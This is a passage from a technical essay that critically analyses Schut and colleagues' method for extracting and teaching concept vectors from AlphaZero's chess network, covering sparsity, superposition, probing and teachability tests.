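| 4 | First player | 6 | 3 |
| Total | | 40 | 21 |

The printed formula could also be read as allowing a branch after five moves, which would bring the total to 45.

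Every inequality in the article's formula requires the concept to be stronger in the best line than in the alternative, even when the alternative starts with a weaker reply by the opponent. But a weaker reply makes the line better for the first player. If the concept is the first player's pressure on the enemy king, a poor defence allows more pressure than a good one, while the formula requires more pressure after the good defence. For concepts that belong to one player, 16 of the 40 inequalities therefore seem to point the wrong way. A concept that belongs to neither player, such as how blocked the pawns are, would not have this problem.

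### Three explanations for a choice

Schut and colleagues distinguish three reasons AlphaZero might prefer one rollout to another. In active planning, the preferred rollout increases the presence of a concept, such as the activity of the player's pieces. In prophylactic planning, it avoids increasing one, for example by not letting the opponent win a piece. The choice can also be arbitrary, when both rollouts contain the same concepts to the same degree and lead to positions of about equal value.

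Active planning uses the inequalities as written, and prophylactic planning reverses them. If v is the smallest vector that scores the chosen rollout higher by some margin, then −v is the smallest that scores it lower by the same margin. Both have the same L1 norm and use the same neurons. "The plan increases the king's safety" and "the plan avoids danger to the king" therefore describe the same direction in latent space with opposite signs, and solving the program cannot show which description is better.

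Schut and colleagues discard pairs of rollouts that the search barely distinguishes, to exclude arbitrary choices. According to the preprint, they require a gap of 0.20 in value, a gap of 10% in visit count, or both. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. On that scale, 0.20 separates an even position from one where a player can expect to score 60% of the points, a substantial advantage between strong players.

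Rollouts had a depth of 5 or 10, and the inequalities covered either both players' positions or only one player's. The one-player version uses every second depth and suits concepts that matter only to the side carrying out the plan. At depth 5, the limit T − 5 is zero, so there can be no later branches.

Schut and colleagues searched for new concepts mainly in layers 19 and 23. They recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games, then counted how many independent directions each set spanned. AlphaZero's games spanned more at both layer 19 (8,269 against 7,857) and layer 23 (6,771 against 6,544). The boards in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, since the network's raw inputs spanned 728 directions for those games and 730 for the human ones. The extra directions suggest that these layers represent something that human games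 do not contain, although a direction need not correspond to a concept.

### Choosing the positions

Because most positions in a chess game call for nothing unusual, Schut and colleagues looked for positions that depend on something AlphaZero learned late in training, reasoning that late concepts are more likely to be complex and new to people. They compared the final network with an earlier version 75 Elo points weaker (Elo is the standard rating scale for chess strength) and kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two networks' policies preferred different moves. In the preprint, they report finding 3,974 such positions in 1,308 games, or about three per game.

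The two versions are close in strength, 75 Elo points apart. A footnote in the preprint gives the stronger one an expected score of 0.68 against the weaker, but the standard Elo formula gives about 0.61 for that gap. A small gap is useful here because a much weaker network would also differ from the stronger one on moves that any strong player understands.

Disagreement can also have less interesting causes. Two moves may be equally good, as with the Ruy Lopez moves on which separately trained AlphaZero networks differed. Filtering by the gaps in value and visits should remove some of these cases. The final network may also be the one that is wrong, since the selection compares the policies without search.

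Even when a position does require a concept learned late in training, the vector found from it may represent a different concept. Disagreement between the two versions determines which positions are included, but the inequalities compare two rollouts from a single search tree, so the worse rollout may not begin with the move the weaker version preferred. If it begins with an obvious blunder, the vector may only capture what is wrong with that blunder, which the weaker version had probably learned too.

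### Vectors that fit only one position

As with the static concepts, a vector that fits the examples is weak evidence of a concept. A depth-10 rollout gives only 40 inequalities and a layer has thousands of neurons, so the program will usually return a sparse vector for a position whether or not there is a concept to find.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of their vectors apply to only one position. Poupart trained autoencoders on contrasts between better and worse lines and similarly found that some learned features responded to only one line of play, like entries in a lookup table.

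The later steps are well suited to catching this fault. For each vector, Schut and colleagues look for prototypes, which are other positions where the vector also scores the chosen rollout at least as high as a worse one at every depth. A vector fitted to the quirks of one position should have few prototypes, or unrelated ones. The teachability filter then tests whether a weaker network trained on some of the prototypes improves on the rest. If the prototypes are unrelated, training on them should help little more than training on random positions.

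### Plans with several concepts

The optimisation searches for one vector per plan, but a plan may have several purposes. AlphaZero might move a knight both to protect the king and to free a rook. A vector for either purpose, or a mixture of the two, could satisfy the inequalities. Minimising the L1 norm does not guarantee a vector for a single purpose, because a mixture can have the smallest norm if different neurons separate the rollouts at different depths.

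Worse rollouts that branch off later help separate two purposes behind a plan if one of these rollouts achieves only one of the purposes. Filtering for teachability helps less. It would remove a mixture of concepts whose prototypes have little in common, but it would keep one whose parts regularly occur together. For example, if king protection and rook activity usually occur together in the prototypes, a student can learn both at once and improve on new positions that also combine them. Schut and colleagues leave how several concepts combine in one plan to future work.

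### Vectors that track who is winning

The chosen rollout leads to the position that AlphaZero's search rates highest. As with the strategic puzzles, a vector that measures only how well the player is doing could rank the two rollouts correctly. Requiring a value gap of 0.20 makes this more likely, because it guarantees that the player is doing better in one rollout than in the other. Layer 19 is also a likely place to find such a vector, because the branch that estimates the game's result takes its input from there.

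Any useful chess concept should correlate with winning, so the correlation is a problem only if the vector contains nothing else. Such a vector would amount to "play the move that leaves you better off," which nobody can learn from.

How easily a vector representing the network's estimate of winning can satisfy the inequalities depends on which positions and branches are used. AlphaZero's network receives the board from the perspective of the player to move. If it also represents the expected result from that perspective, the estimate is higher in the chosen rollout when the first player is to move and lower when the opponent is. With only one player's positions and no later branches, a winning-estimate vector with the right sign could satisfy every inequality. Using both players' positions would exclude it, unless the network also represents White's or Black's chances separately, which it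 could do because its input includes the player's colour. Adding branches at the opponent's turn would exclude both kinds of winning-estimate vector, but also genuine concepts that belong to one player.

Poupart's results are some indirect evidence against a single direction in Leela Chess Zero that always indicates who is winning. A linear classifier trained to tell better lines from worse ones reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only about 0.58, where guessing would give about 0.5. If such a direction existed, the classifier should have done better. But the score could also be low because the classifier used autoencoder features that describe one square at a time, or because the worse lines were random samples that could be nearly as good as the best. Poupart leaves open how much the choice of worse lines affects the results. A vector fitted to one position also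 doesn't need a universal direction, because it can use whichever neurons happen to follow the value estimate in that position.

The later filters aren't designed to catch a vector that only tracks AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning. The prototypes of such a vector would be positions where one line is clearly better than another. These may well teach a weak student more than random positions do, so the vector could pass the teachability test. The novelty filter keeps a vector if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct it better than directions from human games do, whether or not the vector tracks the value estimate. A more direct check would compare the vector's scores with AlphaZero's value estimates over many positions, then test the vector on pairs of lines with equal value. If it still ranked those lines consistently, it would have to be measuring something other than who is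 winning.

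## Whether a sparse vector is a minimal concept

A minimal concept contains nothing irrelevant to it. In the journal article, Schut and colleagues write that minimality "is achieved by encouraging sparsity" through the L1 norm.

The argument for minimality is that every non-zero coordinate adds to the L1 norm, so the solution keeps a coordinate only if setting it to zero would break a constraint. Every neuron left in the solution therefore helps to separate at least one pair of examples. If the neurons that help are also the ones relevant to the concept, the vector contains nothing irrelevant.

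If the program has a margin, everything before the last sentence can be proved. The last sentence is an assumption, and it can fail even with two neurons. Suppose every bird in a set of photos is sitting on a branch. One neuron responds to beaks, and its activation is 1 higher on photos with birds than on their partners. The other responds to birds on branches, and its activation is 2 higher. With a margin of 1, the L1 solution is (0, 0.5), which ignores the beak neuron. No non-zero vector could be sparser, but this one still mixes birds with branches, which the definition was meant to exclude.

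### The L1 norm and the number of non-zero coordinates

The most direct way to get a sparse vector is to minimise the number of non-zero coordinates, often called the L0 norm. This is usually impractical because there are too many combinations of neurons to search. A layer of 16,384 neurons contains about 730 billion sets of three. The L1 norm is used instead because it turns the search into a linear program.

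The vector with the smallest L1 norm doesn't always have the fewest non-zero coordinates. For example, with three neurons, the activations of two pairs of positions might differ by (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). The vector (1, 0, 0) separates both pairs using only the first neuron and has an L1 norm of 1, but (0, 1/3, 1/3) also separates them and has a norm of only 2/3. The L1 program returns two non-zero coordinates when one would be enough, because the second and third neurons produce larger differences and can have smaller weights.

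Because of this preference for neurons with large activations, the L1 solution can depend on how the neurons are scaled. In an ordinary ReLU network, tripling the first neuron's output and dividing every weight applied to it by three would leave the network's behavior unchanged. But the differences would become (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 3), and the L1 solution would switch to (1/3, 0, 0). Rescaling every neuron to the same typical size before solving the program would remove this dependence, though a researcher would still have to choose how to measure typical size.

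Under some conditions, the L1 solution is also the sparsest one. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) cites results by David Donoho on this question. A standard guarantee applies when the constraints are equations. Each neuron has a list of its differences, one per pair, and the lists are rescaled to have the same Euclidean norm. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two lists. If a vector with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zero coordinates solves the equations, it is both the sparsest solution and the one with the smallest L1 norm.

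This guarantee is a poor fit for AlphaZero, because the constraints are inequalities and there are far more neurons than constraints. With 40 constraints, 16,384 lists cannot all be nearly at right angles. By a known lower bound, μ is at least 0.158, so even for equations the guarantee would cover only vectors with at most three non-zero coordinates. If even one pair of neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.9, it would cover only vectors with one non-zero coordinate. The L1 solution may still be close to the sparsest, but the theory does not guarantee it.

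### Correlated neurons

Neurons that carry similar information cause a different problem. Suppose two neurons both track king safety, and in every training pair their activations differ by 2 and 1.9 between the two positions. The L1 solution is (0.5, 0), which puts all the weight on the first neuron. In a new sample, the differences might be 1.9 and 2, and the solution becomes (0, 0.5). These two vectors are at right angles, although each ranks all the pairs in both samples correctly. Minimising ordinary length instead would give about (0.26, 0.25) for the first sample and (0.25, 0.26) for the second.

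A neuron can be relevant to the concept even if its coordinate is zero. The coordinate may be zero only because another neuron served the same purpose slightly better on these examples. Someone who treats the non-zero coordinates as a list of the concept's components could therefore get a different list from each sample.

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem in the lasso, a form of linear regression that adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. Tibshirani shows that a lasso problem has either exactly one solution or infinitely many. In one example with five observations and ten variables, two algorithms returned different solutions to the same problem. One used four variables and the other used only three of those four, so whether the fourth variable seemed important depended on the algorithm.

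Such ties are rare when the data vary continuously. The solution is unique if the variables are in "general position", a result that *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) sets as an exercise. Roughly, this means that no variable's column of data is an exact combination of a few others, up to sign, with weights that add up to 1. Tibshirani shows that data drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this condition with probability one, however many variables there are, and that the uniqueness result extends to other smooth, strictly convex measures of error.

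Schut and colleagues' program has no such error term, and ReLU maps many different inputs to exactly zero, so the theorem does not apply directly. Exact ties are probably uncommon in practice, but the solution can switch from one neuron to the other between samples even without them, as it does in the king-safety example, where each sample has a single solution.

### Few constraints guarantee few non-zero coordinates

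Some optimal vector has no more non-zero coordinates than there are constraints. To see why, suppose there are m constraints and an optimal vector v has more than m non-zero coordinates. Each neuron with a non-zero coordinate has a list of m differences, one per constraint. More than m lists of m numbers cannot be independent, so some weighted combination of them, with weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. Let w be the vector of these weights, with zeros for all the other neurons. Adding any multiple of w to v leaves every pair's score difference unchanged, so all the constraints still hold.

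For small steps along w, no coordinate of v changes sign, so the L1 norm changes at a constant rate. If it fell in one direction, v would not have been optimal. The norm must therefore stay the same, and we can keep moving until some coordinate reaches zero. This gives another optimal vector with one fewer non-zero coordinate, and we can repeat the step until m or fewer remain.

The proof doesn't depend on what the constraints represent, so they could come from a deep strategic idea or from random numbers. In the extreme case of a single pair, the solution can put all its weight on the neuron with the largest difference. The resulting vector is as sparse as possible but gives almost no information about the concept.

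The bound is severe for AlphaZero's rollouts. The last column of the table shows how many single neurons would satisfy every inequality by chance if each neuron's differences had random signs. This count includes neurons that work with a negative weight.

| Rollouts compared | Inequalities (and most non-zero coordinates needed) | Share of 16,384 neurons | Single neurons expected to fit by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
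| Depth 5, both players | 5 | 0.03% | 1,024 |
| Depth 10, both players, no later branches | 10 | 0.06% | 32 |
| Depth 10, one player, with later branches | 21 | 0.13% | 0.02 |
| Depth 10, both players, with later branches | 40 | 0.24% | 0.00000003 |

At depth 5, about a thousand neurons could each separate the two lines alone without representing anything that matters to the plan. The real number could be higher, because successive positions in a line are similar, so a neuron that is more active at one depth will often be more active at the next. It could also be lower, because a neuron that is inactive in both lines cannot satisfy a positive margin.

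The later branches make accidental fits much less likely, but they also raise the limit on how many coordinates the vector may need. A vector that satisfied 40 inequalities with four neurons would be more impressive than one that needed 38 neurons, but neither the preprint by Schut and colleagues nor the main text of the journal article reports how many coordinates are non-zero in any of the vectors. Counting them would also require a cut-off, because some solvers return very small numbers instead of exact zeros.

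### Turning the axes

Turning the axes changes which vectors are sparse, so it can also change the answer that the L1 program returns. In the earlier three-neuron example, the two pairs differed by (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and the L1 solution was (0.5, 0, 0). Now turn the first two axes by 45 degrees, so that one new axis points halfway between the first two neurons. The activations stay where they are, but their coordinates change, and so do those of the concept vector:

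| Vector in the old axes | Old L1 norm | Coordinates in the new axes | New L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (0.354, −0.354, 0) | 0.707 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | (0.707, 0, 0) | 0.707 |

In the new axes, the old solution has two non-zero coordinates. A different vector with only one non-zero coordinate also satisfies both constraints and has the same norm, 0.707. This is the lowest norm in these axes for any vector that satisfies them, and every vector between the two also reaches it.

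The tied vectors are 45 degrees apart and can give opposite results on new positions. If a pair differs by (1, −2, 0) in the old axes, (0.5, 0, 0) gives a gap of 0.5 in favour of the positive example, while (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives a gap of 0.5 in favour of the negative one. Minimising ordinary length would return the same vector in either coordinate system, because rotating the axes does not change lengths. An L1 solution depends on the axes as well as the examples, so the choice of axes needs a justification.

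### Why the neuron axes might be the right ones

The usual justification for treating the neurons' own axes as meaningful, which Elhage and colleagues gave, is that the network applies a function such as ReLU to each neuron separately. ReLU turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). In axes turned by 45 degrees, the original point has coordinates (0, −1.41), which ReLU would turn into (0, 0). Because the result depends on which axes ReLU acts along, training can give the neurons' own axes a meaning that other axes lack. Interpretability researchers call such a coordinate system a privileged basis.

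The residual stream of a language model is the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that nothing there acts on one coordinate at a time, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with the axes. Sparsity is therefore easier to justify when Schut and colleagues' method is applied to AlphaZero's ReLU layers than it would be in a residual stream.

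Recent work on language models supports using the neuron axes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons represented individual steps, such as finding the city's state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

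This shows that neurons can be useful units, but it is not enough to show that a sparse vector is a minimal concept, because a hundred neurons may control a behaviour even if most of them also do other things.

Superposition is the main reason to expect that sparse vectors and minimal concepts differ. In the pentagon example, a network stores five features in two neurons, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. If the first feature points along the first neuron's axis, the second has the direction (0.31, 0.95), which has no zeros, although the second feature is just as simple as the first. Given pairs that differ only in the second feature, the L1 program puts all the weight on the second neuron and returns (0, 1.05).

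This sparser vector no longer responds to the first feature, which is an improvement. But making it sparser has doubled the interference from the third feature, which has nothing to do with the concept. The third feature now gets 62% of the second feature's score, up from 31% for a vector pointing straight along the second feature's direction. The training pairs never varied the third feature, so nothing in the program kept the vector from responding to it.

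Superposition can also make linear scores fail altogether. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a flat boundary between inputs with and without a concept might not stay flat when a network represents many concepts in fewer dimensions. For example, a network might store three features in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another. If all three are active at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as when none is active, so no concept vector, sparse or otherwise, could distinguish the two cases. This seldom happens in a network that rarely activates its features together, but a chess plan that combines several ideas could be an exception.

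### What k-sparse probing found

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* measured directly how many neurons a feature needs. It used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights, and varied k to see how accuracy changed. A k-sparse probe fixes this limit in advance rather than using the L1 norm to encourage zeros.

Finding the best k neurons is computationally hard, so the paper compared several methods. The simplest ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples. Another trains a classifier with an L1 penalty and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. For small k, the researchers could also run an algorithm that finds a set and proves that no other is better, though they first narrowed the candidates to the neurons with the largest average differences. In every case, they then trained a new classifier on only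 the selected neurons.

They applied this to seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and over 100 features in ten categories, from programming languages to the occupations of people named in the text. To study the effect of model size, they gradually reduced k from 256 to 1 and measured F1 on held-out text. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. However, the number changed little with size for parts of speech and compound words, and some features seemed to need more neurons in larger models, perhaps because a broad feature had split into narrower ones.

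Some single neurons did well, including one that responded almost only to French text. To test whether the network used such neurons, the researchers fixed their output at zero. Removing one this way increased the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. A single neuron can therefore detect a concept very well while contributing little to how the network handles it.

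The compound words gave the opposite result. When the researchers compared each of 21 phrases with phrases that shared one of its words, many individual neurons seemed to detect one of the 21 almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers examined. This three-neuron vector was closer to a minimal concept than any of the one-neuron vectors, because the three neurons rarely responded together to other phrases.

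A probe can need three neurons because a simple concept is in superposition and spread over all three, or because the concept combines three simpler ones. For example, "living female soccer player" could need one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. The probe's accuracy would rise from k = 1 to k = 3 in both cases, so the number of non-zero coordinates alone cannot distinguish them.

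The choice of negative examples matters as much as the count. If a researcher looks for a "politician" feature by comparing politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will score well. If the negatives are other people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negatives to affect the score. A vector containing only this neuron would therefore be highly accurate by this measure, even though it represents a broader concept than its label.

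Later researchers mostly kept the method and changed what they applied it to. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the comparison with concepts that tend to occur together. Choosing neurons with an L1-penalised classifier worked better when only a few were chosen, but ranking them by average difference generally overtook it somewhere between five and ten neurons. This slightly favours the L1 program used by Schut and colleagues, which is closer to the classifier than to the ranking, but only if their vectors use just a few neurons.

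The technique has also become a standard test for learned dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used it to check whether one or five dictionary features were enough to solve 113 language tasks and classify images from six datasets. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) warns that a probe can be highly accurate even if no feature represents the concept. A probe for one concept can succeed by detecting another concept that usually appears with it, as the beak probe could by detecting the branch.

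### Measuring minimality directly

One way to test whether a sparse vector is minimal is to remove one neuron, refit the weights of the others on the training pairs, and compare accuracy on new positions before and after. If the accuracy stays the same, the vector did not need that neuron. Testing the removal on the training pairs would be uninformative, because removing any neuron with a non-zero weight from an L1 solution breaks at least one constraint.

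Refitting matters because the remaining weights may have to increase. In the three-neuron example, the shortest vector is (4/9, 1/9, 1/9). Deleting its second and third coordinates leaves a gap of 8/9 in both training pairs. The ranking is still correct, but the gap is below the margin of 1. Raising the first weight to 0.5 restores the margin.

Researchers can also delete coordinates in groups. If a vector mixes king protection with rook activity, and different neurons represent each, one part of the vector might pick out positions about the king and the other positions about the rooks. Each part would then be a better candidate for a minimal concept than the whole vector. To find redundant neurons, researchers can exclude all the neurons in a vector and solve the program again. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* recommends this kind of repeated pruning because the sparsest probe may miss important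 neurons that duplicate one another on the examples used.

Fitting the vector again on new examples tests whether its sparsity comes from the concept or from having too few constraints. If a concept depends on eight neurons, the number of non-zero coordinates should level off near eight as the number of pairs grows from 40 to 400 and then to 4,000. If the program is fitting accidental patterns in the examples, the number should keep rising, because each new accident may require another neuron. Two vectors fitted to separate samples of the same concept should also share many neurons. Two random sets of 40 neurons out of 16,384 share about 0.1 neurons on average, so even a modest overlap would be notable. However, vectors for unrelated concepts would be a fairer comparison than random sets.

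When neurons are correlated, two vectors may use different neurons for the same concept, so it is better to compare how they rank new positions. The test also needs examples that the original vector did not select. Schut and colleagues choose prototypes because the vector ranks their rollouts correctly, so a new vector fitted to those prototypes could resemble the old one only because of how they were chosen. Labelled concepts such as the rook avoid this problem because anyone can make more pairs.

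Description length puts sparsity and accuracy on the same scale. It is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and then state the data using that hypothesis. A good hypothesis makes this total smaller than the number of bits needed to state the data alone. Voita and Titov brought this idea to probing in 2020.

For one position with 40 inequalities, stating which way each one goes takes 40 bits if they are like independent coin flips. Naming one neuron out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, naming two takes about 27, and naming three takes about 39. The signs of three neurons' weights take another three bits, which brings the total above 40. Naming 40 neurons takes about 401 bits, ten times as many as stating the directions of the inequalities. By this measure, a vector with 40 non-zero coordinates that fits only one position captures no pattern in that position's inequalities, even though 99.8%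 of its coordinates are zero.

The same vector could save more bits than its description takes if it worked on more positions. If each weight takes five bits, the full description takes about 601 bits, so the vector would have to satisfy all 40 inequalities in each of at least 16 independently chosen positions. In practice it would need more positions, because neighbouring positions in a rollout are similar and their inequalities carry less than one bit each.

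These numbers depend on treating neurons as the vocabulary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) apply description length to a whole dictionary of features and count how many features it takes to describe any one input. Their example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take less space in the long run.

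Peng and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that a network builds every activation from a few features in a well-behaved dictionary. No other such dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer features per input. A dictionary with fewer features in total would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. This notion of a minimal feature does not depend on the neuron axes, because rotating the axes also rotates the dictionary and leaves the number of features the same.

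The theorem requires inputs that cover every combination of features up to the allowed number. If two features always occur together, no method can separate them from the activations alone. A researcher who suspects that a chess vector combines king protection with rook activity would therefore need to find or construct positions where a plan achieves one without the other.

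## Testing whether a concept can be taught to another network

Schut and colleagues use the teachability test to discard vectors that fit only one position or are useless to another network. For each vector, they need prototypes to teach from and a student network that rarely finds the right moves in those prototypes.

### Finding prototypes

For a static concept, Schut and colleagues score a set of positions with the concept vector and keep the top 2.5% as prototypes. In the preprint, they sampled 30,000 positions, so every vector gets 750 prototypes, even if none of the positions contain its concept.

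For a dynamic concept, the vector has to score the chosen rollout at least as high as a worse one at every depth. This is easier to satisfy than the full program with later branches because it involves only one worse rollout. If each inequality were a coin flip, a meaningless vector would satisfy all five at depth 5 in one position out of 32. In a pool of 4,000 positions, it would have about 125 prototypes at depth 5 and about four at depth 10. It would probably have more with real rollouts, because successive positions in a line are similar. A long list of prototypes is therefore weak evidence of a concept, and the teaching step has to distinguish concepts from vectors that meet the condition by chance.

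Ties count as successes here too, so the selected positions include some irrelevant ones where the vector's few neurons are inactive throughout. These positions should make a real concept harder to teach, so they are more likely to make the test miss a good concept than accept a false one.

### Finding a student

Chess is too complex for a network to learn from scratch from a few prototypes, so the student must already understand the game. Schut and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of AlphaZero's network saved during training. The finished network is the teacher. To estimate whether a checkpoint knows a concept, they measure how often it prefers the same move as the teacher:

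agreement = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[argmax πₛ(xᵢ) = argmax πₜ(xᵢ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the test prototypes, πₛ and πₜ are the student's and teacher's policies, and argmax picks the most probable move. The bracket is 1 if the two moves match and 0 otherwise. Neither network uses search. The student is the latest checkpoint with an agreement below 0.2.

Suppose there are five prototypes, and the teacher chooses Qc1, h4, Nd5, Rb1 and g4. A checkpoint that chooses Rxh5, h4, Nxe5, Rd1 and Kh1 matches one of the five moves, so its agreement is exactly 0.2 and it narrowly fails to qualify as the student. An earlier checkpoint that matches none of the moves qualifies. If it chooses Qc1, h4 and Rb1 after training, its agreement rises from 0 to 0.6.

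Low agreement can mean that the student lacks the concept, but it can also mean that the student is bad at chess. The teaching results in the journal article come from a student trained for 16,000 iterations. Many of McGrath and colleagues' probes for human concepts became accurate after 32,000 steps. If the two training runs are comparable, this student also lacked much ordinary chess knowledge. A student that agreed with the teacher on most ordinary positions but on few prototypes would be better evidence of a missing concept.

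The rule can also be used to estimate when AlphaZero learned the concept. Because the rule picks the latest checkpoint with an agreement below 0.2, every later checkpoint has an agreement of at least 0.2. If the rule picked the 16,000-iteration checkpoint, AlphaZero had begun to find the right moves by the next saved checkpoint. The concept may then have started to form quite early, even though the vector came from a position that a much later version of AlphaZero handled differently.

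### Why 97.6% of the candidates failed

Schut and colleagues report that 97.6% of the concepts dropped out at this stage, and they attribute the figure to the condition for selecting a student. On a literal reading, they rejected these concepts before any teaching took place, so the figure is not the share that students failed to learn. The main text gives no separate count of concepts that were taught to a student but not learned.

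It is unclear how this condition could reject a concept. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so an untrained network would match the teacher's choice only about 3% of the time, and a sufficiently early checkpoint should always qualify. Schut and colleagues presumably ruled out very early checkpoints because they wanted a student that understood chess. The condition would then reject concepts whose prototypes even the weakest acceptable student could often solve.

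On this reading, the condition mainly removed concepts that AlphaZero learned early, which are also the least likely to be new to people. It is still surprising that it removed so many, because the search for concepts began with positions where the finished network and a version only 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. The prototypes must have come from a wider pool, or the weaker version would have chosen different moves from the teacher on all of them and qualified as the student every time. Many vectors found in these unusual positions apparently picked out much easier ones.

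Of every 1,000 candidates, 24 survived, and the novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the survivors.

### Teaching the student

Schut and colleagues divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. They then adjust the student's weights by gradient descent to reduce

loss = Σᵢ KL(πₜ(xᵢ), πₛ(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over the training prototypes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For one position it is

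KL(πₜ, πₛ) = Σₐ πₜ(a) × ln(πₜ(a) / πₛ(a))

where a runs over the possible moves. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

For example, suppose a position has three legal moves. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(3.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.33) ≈ 0.88 − 0.18 − 0.11 ≈ 0.58

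If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.09 and the student now prefers the teacher's move. If training changes them only to 0.40, 0.42 and 0.18, the divergence still falls a long way, to 0.18, but the student still prefers the second move. The agreement score would not improve, so it can miss partial learning.

The student is trained to match the teacher's policy in the prototype position, before any search. A dynamic concept, however, comes from comparing whole lines of play found by the search. The student therefore practises choosing one move and is not trained on the rest of the plan. In positions where the teacher's policy and its search rank different moves first, the student may learn a move that does not belong to the plan.

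### The four comparisons

A student that copies a much stronger player will probably improve no matter which positions it trains on. To account for this, Schut and colleagues trained some students on a concept's prototypes and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They used AlphaZero's games rather than human ones because the play is stronger and the positions are closer to what the network had trained on. They also required the random positions to contain meaningful plans. They tested both kinds of student on unseen prototypes and on random positions.

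The students trained on prototypes improved more than the students trained on random positions, both on unseen prototypes and on random positions. The result on random positions is odd if the prototypes teach one specific concept, because the other students had practised on such positions and should have done better on them. It suggests that the prototypes are better training material in general, perhaps because they are harder or have clearer best moves.

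Subtracting the general advantage of prototype training isolates the part specific to the concept. Suppose prototype training raises agreement by 30 points on unseen prototypes and by 20 on random positions, while random training raises it by 10 on both. Prototype training is then ahead by 20 points on prototypes and by 10 on random positions, so only 10 points are specific to the prototypes. Schut and colleagues plot all four learning curves but don't report this difference in the main text.

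They also found that a student trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) on a small set of prototypes played unseen prototypes as well as AlphaZero did after a further 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The preprint gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 and calls the units epochs, although "iterations" makes more sense for self-play. It also gives two figures for the students' training, 50 epochs in the main text and 5 in the appendix.

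The student clearly learns quickly from the prototypes, but the comparison is unfair to self-play because the student copied answers from a finished network, while AlphaZero had to discover them. Self-play was also improving AlphaZero's handling of every kind of position, but the comparison measures only its progress on one kind.

### Prototypes that resemble one another

The student is never given the concept vector, which is only used to choose the positions it trains on. The student could therefore improve because these positions, the prototypes, resemble one another in some way that has little to do with the concept. For example, many of them might come from the same opening, or the teacher's preferred move might often be to push the same pawn. A student that only learned to push this pawn more often would score better on the test without learning when the push is a good idea.

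Schut and colleagues argue that testing on unseen prototypes rules out memorisation. It rules out memorising the test positions themselves, but a random split can still put near-copies of them in the training set. Suppose three prototypes come from the same game and half of all prototypes go into the training set. If one of the three is in the test set, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set. Assigning whole games, or whole openings, to either the training set or the test set would prevent this.

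*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) shows how much test results can depend on the resemblance between training and test positions. The researchers trained AlphaZero-style networks while a separate module steered their search towards forcing moves, then switched the module off to test how much of its tactical knowledge the networks had absorbed. They kept families of similar patterns from appearing in both the training and the test data, and added a set of test positions with a different structure. On that set, the trained networks' margin fell from 17.3 points to 1.3. The paper concludes that exact copying is unlikely but that the networks may have reused small local patterns.

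Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back rank at the start, could supply similar test positions for AlphaZero's concepts. Lomasov and colleagues used it to check whether their concept vectors depended on memorised openings, but they did not teach the concepts to a student network. A student should benefit in at least some Chess960 positions if it has learned a strategic idea, but not if it has learned only the habits of a particular opening.

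The appendix to the preprint describes another control for resemblance, in which a random vector with normally distributed coordinates selects the prototypes used for comparison. This is a better control than random positions because the same procedure selects both sets of prototypes. But the random vector has weight on every neuron, whereas a concept vector may use only a few. Positions that strongly activate the same few neurons are likely to resemble one another more than positions chosen by the random vector. The random vector should therefore have as many non-zero coordinates as the concept vector, on neurons that are about as active.

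Reversing the sign of the concept vector would give an even closer match, since −v uses the same neurons. The prototypes of −v are positions where the concept is weaker throughout the chosen line. If training on these helped just as much with the prototypes of v, the direction of the concept would not matter. Researchers could also ignore the vector and pick the positions whose activations are closest to those of a few prototypes. If this worked as well as using the vector, resemblance alone could explain the results.

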